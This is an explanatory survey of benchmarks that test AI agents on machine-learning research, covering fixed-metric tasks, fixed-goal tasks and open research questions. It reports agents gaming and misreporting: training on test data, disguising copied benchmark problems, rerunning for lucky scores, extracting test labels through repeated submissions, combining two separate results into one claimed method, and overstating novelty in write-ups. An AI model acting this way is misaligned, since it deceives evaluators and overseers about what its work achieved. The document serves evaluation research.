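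Xuan calls these problems open-ended, and the agent can rewrite any approach it likes and decide how to spend its 12 hours. But the evaluators choose the problem, the starting point and the score, so these are fixed-metric tasks by the definitions used here. On average, both leading agents passed the expert solution within two hours, and their best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already established in the field. This suggests that many established solutions leave room for improvement that nobody had taken the time to find. Finding such improvements is valuable and makes up a lot of real research, but it is only weak evidence that the agents could develop a method that a field lacks.

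*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026, supports the same conclusion with evidence from a single task. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as efficiently as possible. The study uses a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight GPUs and no internet access, and knew that a better recipe existed but not what it was.

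The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the 690-step gap between the baseline and the record. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes, such as averaging the model's weights near the end of training, all resembled published ones.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. It asked them to do post-training, the stage that turns a base language model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. In each run, the agent received one of four small base models and had to raise its score on one of seven benchmarks. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data, so it had to choose both the data and the training method.

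The best agent in the original paper, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. The base models averaged 7.5% without further training, and 18.1% with worked examples in the prompt for most of the benchmarks. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected progress to about 30% to be fairly easy.

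Agents have since passed that point on at least one of the four models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol brought Qwen3-4B to an average of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developers' version. On function calling, where a model has to write a correct command for another program, the agent's model scored 93.5% and the developers' scored 84%. On creative writing, the agent's model scored 13.6% and the developers' scored 49.2%. The developers wanted one model that does everything reasonably well, while the agent could train a separate model for each benchmark, so matching their average would not mean it had done the same job.

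PostTrainBench also shows that a fixed metric doesn't guarantee a verifier, because an LLM judge scores two of its seven benchmarks, creative writing and health advice. When averaging the scores, Rank and colleagues give more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' post-training achieved less, so a point on competition mathematics counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

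### What a fixed metric can and cannot show

Fixed-metric tasks are a good test of experimental work because an agent has to write code that runs, find its own bugs, and make the most of limited computing time. In the speedrun study, nearly all the models had similar ideas, and the differences came mostly from how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a single unlucky run or concluded from a crash in their own code that it didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique to bugs in its own code. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results, retested failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed components that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together.

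The choice of what to run can also be measured. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) had an agent on AIRS-Bench write 15 candidate programs at each step, but it could run only one. With a random choice, the agent's average score was 0.684. The score rose to 0.711 when a language model picked the candidate after reading the code, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. Running all 15 and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time against the agent, gave 0.748. Keeping the one with the best test score, which a real agent could not see, gave 0.759. Picking the best candidate at every step would therefore have added only about 0.075 to the random-choice score in this set-up, and the model with pilot experiments achieved about 60% of that gain.

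Every hypothesis these agents form is that a particular change will improve the score, and the next run usually shows whether it was right. An agent that studies why a training method works has no such signal, and must decide for itself what result would count against its explanation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in Kaggle competitions, which come with a clear problem, clean data and a clear metric, whereas in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem".

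A fixed-metric task also can't show whether an agent would drop a bad question. In the speedrun, a recipe that needs fewer steps but makes each step slower could win on the step count and be useless in practice. A researcher might point this out and propose a different metric, but doing so wouldn't improve the score. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such speedruns would carry over to real model training, and the agents had no reason to investigate this.

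Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new methods reflects a limit of the models or is an artefact of the speedrun. People have already spent a long time improving the recipe, and a new method may perform worse than a well-tuned old one until someone tunes it too. Instructing an agent to keep beating its best result also favours small, safe changes. The same models might do something more original in a task that rewarded it, so these results are poor evidence of whether the models can be original.

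### Random seeds and repeated attempts

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs of identical code with different seeds end with slightly different losses. Many of the agents in the speedrun study also discovered that even runs with the same seed give slightly different results, because GPUs do not always perform calculations in the same order. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned this. The variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on one seed and detect differences that would otherwise have required many more runs.

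Prime Intellect accepted a recipe only if its average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the nominal 3.28. A recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would have about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. But an agent that submitted 100 slightly different recipes of this kind would have a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Prime Intellect fixed the eight seeds and the verification rules after agents in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Agents in Epoch AI's test similarly repeated training runs in the hope of a lucky score.

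Evaluators can benefit from luck in the same way as agents, if they report the best of several attempts. Chan and colleagues calculated how o1-preview's medal rate would change with more attempts. If an agent wins a medal in c of n runs, the chance that a random selection of k of those runs includes at least one medal is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that wins a medal in two of 16 runs succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt, but 77% of the time with eight. Over all 75 competitions, o1-preview's rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. The second figure is legitimate if somebody can recognise the best attempt without looking at the test score. Otherwise it overstates what a user would get.

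Agents also vary between runs. In the speedrun study, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. At that point the best runs of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were at 3,100, 3,120 and 3,125 steps, so their order could easily be due to chance. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the final figures describe a model's best run rather than a typical one. Variation between runs is far too small to explain Fable 5's lead, but the order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

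PostTrainBench also uses too few runs, three per configuration, to rank its top agents. The three best agents in the original paper averaged 23.2%, 21.6% and 21.4%, with standard deviations between runs of 1.1 to 2.4 points. On function calling alone, Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

### Leaks, cheating and faulty verifiers

Chan and colleagues checked in two ways for signs that memorised solutions had raised the scores on MLE-bench. First they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it gave to each successive token of the competition page and of popular discussions of winning solutions. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. Then they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and the medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. Both results suggest that memorisation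 did little to raise GPT-4o's scores, but they provide little evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, which have had two more years of public Kaggle solutions to learn from.

The leaks on PostTrainBench happened during the runs. Rank and colleagues banned training on test data and had an LLM judge inspect each run's code. In a later round of tests, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded an entire science benchmark and repeated it ten times so that the model would memorise it. Kimi K2.5 copied the style of test questions into examples that it labelled synthetic, and in another run it abandoned training and submitted the developers' finished model. Opus 4.6 disguised some copied problems by renaming their functions. A flagged run gets the untrained base model's score, but violations that the judge misses go unpenalised.

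Some leaks are accidental. The function-calling benchmark has a section labelled "train" that contains the test data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently without recognising the mistake. The same agent produced one of the paper's most striking results, scoring 89% on function calling with a model for which Google's own version scored 67%. The agent's repeated training on the test data is a reason to treat that result with some caution.

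Rank and colleagues' data cast doubt on their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. They base it on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, and had no flags.

The verifier can also be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes tasks on which every agent scored zero because the reference solution and the verifier contained the same mistake. The reference solution passed, so the tasks looked sound, but the verifier rejected every correct answer. Such tasks are easy to mistake for very hard ones, so the developers trust a score of zero only after an independent check of the expected answer against the original problem.

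Evaluators can prevent some cheating by locking parts of the program, but this also takes decisions away from the agent. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, built an earlier version of the speedrun that measured training time in seconds. An agent could have won by changing the validation text or redefining the loss, so their software restored both, along with the training data, before every run. Their system still reduced the time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower precision. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the lock also rules out genuine improvements to the loss function, but they accepted this because they had no reliable way to distinguish improvements from tricks automatically.

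## Tasks that fix the goal and leave the method open

Jin and colleagues locked the loss function because their software could not distinguish a better loss function from a trick. In a fixed-goal task, the grader has to make that kind of distinction, because the measured result can be accurate even if the agent's method contributed nothing to it. The grader therefore has to find out what produced the gain and, if the goal was a new method, whether the method is new.

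*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a typical case from a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both improved on the starting program, and luck is an unlikely explanation because the testers ran each solution 200 times. But most of the gain came from shortening the training. The original program made 10.5 passes through the images, which was more than it needed, and every run of both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75. Cutting passes is a fair way to win a task with a fixed metric, but it is little evidence that the models invented a method.

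### InnovationEval

InnovationEval, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tests whether agents can invent a post-training technique as good as a recent human one. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, as the technique to match. They also set a strong existing baseline for the agents to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results, and decide whether to continue.

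The main result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent's method achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline's score) / (SDPO's score − baseline's score).

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training significantly slower. Because of this, Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times. They also counted only the part of Sol's method within the task's scope, which reduced the figure to 15%.

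Running time can matter a lot. Suppose that after ten hours of training, the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 70. A new method scores 57 after the same number of training steps, which is 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but each step takes twice as long. After ten hours it scores only 53, or 15% of the gain. The 15% figure is more useful to someone who pays for GPUs by the hour, but the 35% figure might be fairer if the method is slow only because the agent wrote inefficient code that an engineer could speed up.

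Owen and Bye also excluded the gains from both agents' nearly identical reruns. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. A method that does nothing would therefore appear to gain 1.5 points. The agents' task was to produce a technique, and luck doesn't carry over to the next training run. If the task were to produce one good model, there would be a case for keeping a lucky run, because that model may really be better than the others. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the gains don't count in any of these cases.

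The rest of Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Neither write-up made such problems easy to see. In both, the agents described their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye did not find the write-ups directly untrue, so a grader who read only the write-up could have accepted it. They conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully.

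While Owen and Bye were finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra, whose top score Owen and Bye attribute mostly to memorisation, searched the starting code for "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its submission. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result. Agents that had the idea still had trouble making it work, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the low scores.

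The reported score depended on a series of human judgments:

- Owen and Bye chose SDPO as the standard and a strong existing method as the baseline. The same technique would have earned a higher percentage against a less successful paper.
- They judged which models had probably seen the paper, and interpreted those models' scores differently.
- They decided which training runs were repeats rather than real experiments, and ruled the resulting gains out of scope.
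- They decided to compare methods at similar running times.
- They judged whether the mechanism that each agent described was responsible for its gain.
- They judged whether that mechanism was new, given what researchers had already published.

An evaluator could write a rule about running time before the test starts. Writing a rule for whether a mechanism is new would be much harder, and the judgment about repeats depended partly on reading the agents' transcripts.

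InnovationEval's evidence is still thin. It covers one comparison method and a handful of agents, and Owen and Bye describe the results as early. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because researchers publish the ideas that work, and plenty of human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours presumably end with nothing to publish. Sol's 15% therefore doesn't mean it did 15% as well as a typical research team would have. However, the test gives fairly good evidence that these agents could not reliably produce an innovation of this quality, and that their accounts of their success were misleading.

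### Withholding the method of a published paper

Before InnovationEval, evaluators had looked for a compromise between competitions and whole research projects. *MLRC-Bench*, from April 2025, took its tasks from machine learning research competitions, which require a new method but still have a measure of performance. However, a model's training data may include the winning solutions, and *ResearchGym* does not count MLRC-Bench among the benchmarks that avoid this risk.

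ResearchGym, from February 2026, used five papers that had received special recognition at leading conferences in 2025. The team started with 1,387 papers, used a language model to filter them to 90, and chose the final five by hand. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, the baselines and the scoring scripts. They temporarily put the method back to check that their set-up reproduced the published scores. Agents could search the web, but only for pages from before October 2024, and the team blocked 160 addresses related to the papers.

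An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each paper three times. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so these figures are mostly of historical interest, but the difficulties of grading the runs remain relevant.

ResearchGym's main measure divides the agent's score by the paper's score. The table below compares this ratio with the share of gain that InnovationEval uses, for the best run on two of the tasks. In one, a model had to learn new classes of data without forgetting old ones. In the other, the agent had to identify which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. This second task had two versions of the measure.

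| Measure | Agent | Baseline | Paper | Agent / paper | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new and old classes | 80.42 | 86.75 | 88.01 | 0.91 | −5.0 |
| Time series, version A | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 9.4 |
| Time series, version Z | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.87 | −1.7 |

The ratio is too generous for a fixed-goal task. The agent scored 0.91 on the first task, but submitting the baseline unchanged would have scored 0.99. The share of gain makes the failure obvious, but because the papers improved only slightly on their baselines, modest differences in the agent's score produce very large positive or negative shares.

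ResearchGym reports that the time-series run, the one that beat the baseline, also surpassed the withheld method. This is true on average, since the ratio of the agent's score to the withheld method's averages 1.07 across two versions of the measure. But the agent scored 27% higher than the withheld method on one version and 13% lower on the other, where it also lost to the baseline. Whether it outdid the researchers depends on how much weight each version deserves. ResearchGym also examined the agent's method and judged it new and complementary to the paper's, which makes the result a better sign of research ability than the score alone would be.

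Elsewhere the team found less novelty than the agents' descriptions suggested. The task descriptions left the approach open, and the prompts strongly encouraged agents to draw ideas from the literature. Yet in more than 20 runs on the class-learning task, every agent trained a small add-on to the network and penalised changes to the parts that mattered for earlier classes. The agents called the results SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. In the task on processing text about materials science, they always wrote rules to keep chemical terms intact, whereas the paper's researchers had collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset. The agents were also free to build a dataset, but none tried.

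An agent could also make a false claim about correct measurements. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve a system that finds images from text and text from images. It produced one version that scored 79.0% on finding text but 0.1% on finding images, and another that scored 79.26% on finding images but 0.1% on finding text. It then reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. The team discovered this when they checked the run and threw out the results.

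To find out whether agents mainly lacked ideas, the team gave some of them a short description of the withheld method. On the class-learning task, the agent with the hint reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly less than the best run without it. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but its component for generating extra practice data never produced any. It scored 71, compared with about 4,100 in the paper. The hint seems to have helped on the materials task, where the agent reached 83% of the paper's score instead of 49%, though this was still below the baseline. The team concludes that execution limited the agents more than a lack of ideas did. Scores varied so much between runs that a few attempts with the hint can't establish this, but the conclusion is consistent with what happened when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper.

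### Restricting what the agent may edit

Graders have fewer explanations for a result to rule out if the agent can change only one part of the system. *MLS-Bench* takes this approach in 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent has to improve a single component, such as a loss function or a block of a network, and cannot change the code that measures the result. It also cannot change general training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but it can change settings that belong to the method. An agent designing an optimizer, for example, can choose how the learning rate changes over time.

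The difficult decision is how much of the code the agent may edit. If the editable region is too large, the agent can find shortcuts, and if it is too small, the agent can't implement a good idea. MLS-Bench makes the region just large enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. It then implements each of those methods inside the region to check that they reproduce their published performance, and revises the task if any of them fails.

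The agent could still raise its score by building a larger model, so the evaluator counts the model's trainable parameters and rejects submissions above a limit. When the team removed this limit from some tasks, the average score did not consistently rise. But several agents submitted oversized models, and some of these beat the best human method and would have counted as discoveries without the limit.

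The scoring discourages methods that work in only one place. On each measure, the worst human baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5, and the task score is the geometric mean over the task's settings:

S_task = (S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K)^(1/K),

where K is the number of settings. A method with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 has an ordinary average of 0.42 but a geometric mean of 0.26, so two good settings can't make up for a failure in the third.

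Agents had 20 actions per task, including three tests. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, while the best human methods averaged 42.6. The human average is below 50 because different methods score best on different measures. Opus 4.6 outscored the human methods in two areas, optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3) and robotics (45.6 against 41.7). The agents had the baselines' full code, so they could have started from the best human method in every task. Their lower average suggests that many of their changes made the methods worse.

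These controls make it likely that a gain comes from the component under study, but they can't establish that the component is new. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as a new method. New parts were rare, and agents usually didn't explain why they should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most structurally different ideas but tended to overstate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 leaned toward careful tuning.

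The team tested this impression with a measure of how much each submission's code overlapped with each baseline. For every submission they computed

q = Σ sᵢβᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the similarity to baseline i and βᵢ is that baseline's score. A submission that mostly resembles strong baselines has a high q. Submissions with a higher q tended to score better, and the pattern was statistically significant on its own for the three models with the lowest scores in this analysis. Some of what MLS-Bench measures in weaker models is therefore probably the ability to pick a good method to imitate.

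Restricting the edits also excludes some legitimate research. An idea that needs both a new architecture and a new way of selecting data won't fit in an editable region designed around existing methods, and the most original ideas are perhaps the most likely to be excluded. For the models tested, the loss was probably small. When agents could edit more of the code, they often made changes unrelated to the problem and got worse results.

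A second experiment instead gave agents more control over their tests. On five tasks about training language models, they could divide a computing budget among up to 20 tests and choose the model size and amount of training text for each. This is closer to the work of a researcher who tries an idea on small models before training a large one. Only GPT-5.4 improved, though it used little of the budget. Opus 4.6 used much of the budget and still did worse than in the standard set-up. An evaluation that fixes the size of every experiment would not reveal this weakness.

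### Scoring gain and novelty separately

MLS-Bench left novelty out of its score and had experts discuss it afterwards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, gave it a number. Their 18 tasks come from machine learning, systems, operations research, science and mathematics, and all have known solutions that somebody could still improve. An agent's solution s gets a performance score V(s), and its gain is

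G(s) = V(s) − V*_known,

where V*_known is the score of the best known solution. Its novelty is

N(s) = C(s) × min D(s, h), over all known solutions h,

where D is the distance between two methods and C is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. Suppose two known solutions score 0.80 and 0.85, and an agent's valid solution scores 0.87. If its distance from the first is 0.7 and from the second 0.2, its gain is 0.02 and its novelty is 0.2. The formula uses the smallest distance because a method that closely resembles any known solution isn't new, however different it is from the others.

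Zhang and colleagues measure performance gain and novelty separately, which lets them distinguish cases that a single score would merge. A solution with a large gain and low novelty is usually a refinement of an existing method. One with high novelty and a gain near zero reaches the same performance in a different way, and may be worth developing. They count both kinds of solution as innovation, and reserve "breakthrough" for those with high gain and high novelty. They classify a novel solution that performs much worse than existing ones as a failed exploration. The agents they tested produced some novel approaches but remained well below the best human results on complex tasks, mainly because their solutions were not robust.

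The novelty score is less objective than its formula makes it look, because AI agents summarise the methods and judge the distance D. The score also depends on how many known solutions the evaluators have collected, since an agent that copies a method missing from the collection will seem original. If there are no known solutions, the formula gives any valid solution infinite novelty, though Zhang and colleagues left such problems out of the benchmark.

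High scores for gain and novelty also don't show that the new part of the method produced the gain. An agent could add an original but useless component to a well-tuned version of a known method and score well on both. Fable 5.1 did something similar in InnovationEval when it advertised a change that contributed little to its score. The usual test is an ablation, in which the researcher removes one component at a time and measures how much performance drops. If performance stays the same without the new component, that component didn't produce the gain.

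### A research aim reduced to one number

A long-term problem in AI safety is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a version of this problem to a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A small, weak language model stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger model stands in for the more capable AI. The agents had to find a way to train the strong model well using only the weak model's supervision.

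The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (P_method − P_weak) / (P_true − P_weak).

P_weak is the weak model's performance, P_true is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and P_method is its performance after training with the agents' method. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. The agents worked on a dataset in which the model chooses the better of two chat responses.

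Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, says these methods were among the most promising in earlier research. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

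The difference is large, but the efforts compared weren't equal. Two people working around the clock for a week could put in at most 336 hours, and they were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be due to selecting lucky results, though luck is unlikely to explain most of a gap this wide.

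The researchers also influenced the choice of method by giving each of the nine agents a different broad direction to explore. A second team of agents without assigned directions progressed more slowly and ended with a lower PGR, because its agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own outputs. Giving agents a fixed sequence of steps worked worse than letting them organise their own work, because it led them to run full experiments before using small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

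For the agents, this was practically a fixed-metric task, and they found several ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with supervision. In a dataset about checking mathematical answers, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In a dataset about checking code, agents wrote tests and ran the code to get the right labels, so they didn't need either the weak or the strong model. Agents also worked out some test labels by changing the prediction for one example and seeing whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and found that limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

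Wen and colleagues' test data included questions that were harder than the training questions or came from different sources. Such questions would normally expose a method that relied on peculiarities of the training data, but some of the shortcuts worked on them too. For instance, the most common answer to a hard mathematical problem may also be correct. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

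Two methods from the chat dataset were tested on the mathematics and code datasets, with changes allowed only to their settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, which was much less for code than for mathematics.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems and a different dataset about helpfulness. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found a good way to get the model to express its preferences, and that a better one might have made the method work. So far, the agents' methods have worked on some new datasets but have not produced a measurable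 gain at production scale.

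## Tasks that give only a research question

An agent that receives only a research question has to decide which hypotheses to test, what data would settle them and when it has answered the question. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could check after every submission whether PGR had risen, but this agent has no such score and usually gets no other signal that its decisions were good.

### What the agent decides, and why no program can score the answer

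One question in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations was whether a language model's personas can "be decomposed, measured, and controlled as positions in a structured 'trait space'". The agent had to work through the model's weights, gather evidence on whether the traits were independent, and test whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained for.

The agent decided the rest. It trained models to show a trait and subtracted the original weights from the new ones, which gives a direction in the space of possible weights. It studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and found that their directions had little in common. David Africa, the expert who graded the paper, objected that the five seemed hand-picked and that the results didn't extend to a set of ten. An established list of personality traits would have given the agent a reason for its selection.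 The task didn't require one, but a researcher would be expected to see the need for it.

A verifier needs a correct answer or a measure of success fixed in advance, and an open question has neither. In its paper on detecting drift, the other agent argued that no detector of the intended kind could work because a few signals inside the prediction model had failed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A program could rerun the code and confirm every figure in the paper, but it couldn't tell how many failed signals would justify a claim about all possible ones.

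Evaluators also can't just compare the agent's findings with the original paper's, because a different approach might give an equally good answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the shadow-evaluation team, similarly says that often nobody can tell right away whether a research project has succeeded.

### The shadow evaluations

The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the results using a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues preferred them as graders to blind conference reviewers, who have less time and often know less about the question.

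Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had web access, GPU credits and $3,000 of model usage, and could delegate work to subagents. The agents originally had five days. When both handed in papers that their own AI reviewer still rated "Weak Reject", the team gave them a sixth day to make the improvements they had proposed. The team also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for more readable rewrites.

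The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Drift detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

On the overall scale, 2 means "Reject" and 1 means "Strong Reject". The conference would not have sent either paper to reviewers, because both ran onto a tenth page and the limit was nine.

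The engineering went much better. The agents wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders, ran hundreds of experiments, and used hundreds of GPU hours without serious trouble. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the drift agent found the fault and fixed it. In a survey of twelve of the study's coauthors before the runs, nine of the eleven who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did.

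The agents also produced some minor findings. The personas agent found that a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not become broadly harmful, which Africa considered significant because earlier work suggested otherwise. The drift agent proposed a simple test that used only the model's predictions. The test beat two established methods on artificial drift, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.60 on real drift. Nguyen found the description too unclear to tell which of two existing methods the agent had reused.

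#### Early retreat

Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to those the graders had started with, but the agents abandoned them very quickly. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was poor, and moved on to something less interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The drift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for a seventh, although more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline.

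Lack of resources doesn't explain this. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check it at any time and had been told to use it. The task may have made the problem worse, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, so an agent with only failed experiments had little choice but to write about them. Even so, a researcher with four days left could have started again.

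The team reviewed the agents' code and records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

#### Disagreement among AI reviewers

Each agent could send its drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and to three outside reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were much more critical. One comment was that "the results hinge on n=1 cells", meaning single runs. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate study, concludes that the Stanford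 tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

The subagents' reviews contained most of the graders' main criticisms. The subagent that reviewed the personas paper called the agent's five traits "the friendliest possible case". But the reviews mixed such points with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

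This could mean that AI reviewers already recognise weak research better than agents can improve it. If so, developers could use AI reviews to train better research agents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their data can't establish this, because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

#### A second model, and the team's own doubts

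To check whether the problem lay with OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, the team gave the drift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent most of its $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for the paper with nearly 100 hours remaining. Unlike the first drift agent, which relied almost entirely on artificial drift, it found and used a dataset with real drift. But its experiments were again too small, and it reported a negative result without a new contribution. The authors' published scores cover only the two Opus papers, so the judgment on this run is the evaluation team's.

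A better scaffold might still help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Nature*, mentions the objection that the system had too few guardrails and that tighter constraints would solve some of its problems. The team had already tried such rules. After pilot runs in which agents explored too little, it barred them from writing in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but they still settled too early. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems. The team couldn't use Fable 5 for the research itself because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

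Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their own views could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs, because some core members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon. The coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into early conclusions.

The graders were not neutral either, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he would have left out of a real review. An answer could miss that point and still be good. However, the main criticisms were that datasets were small and conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and these don't depend on preferring one approach. Other experts can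 also check the criticisms because the reviews are published, though the team withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question whose original paper was still private.

The study consists of five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots with the model's reasoning turned off. This is enough to show that agents can fail in this way, but too little to estimate how often they do.

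### Conditions set before the research starts

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to state their conditions in advance, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' graders decided what was wrong with the papers after reading them. The benchmark covers computational and physical sciences, including quantum computing, plasma physics, materials science and scientific machine learning. Ten scientists, almost all with current or past positions at US national laboratories, contributed 15 unpublished directions for following up existing papers. Each direction could be pursued entirely in code.

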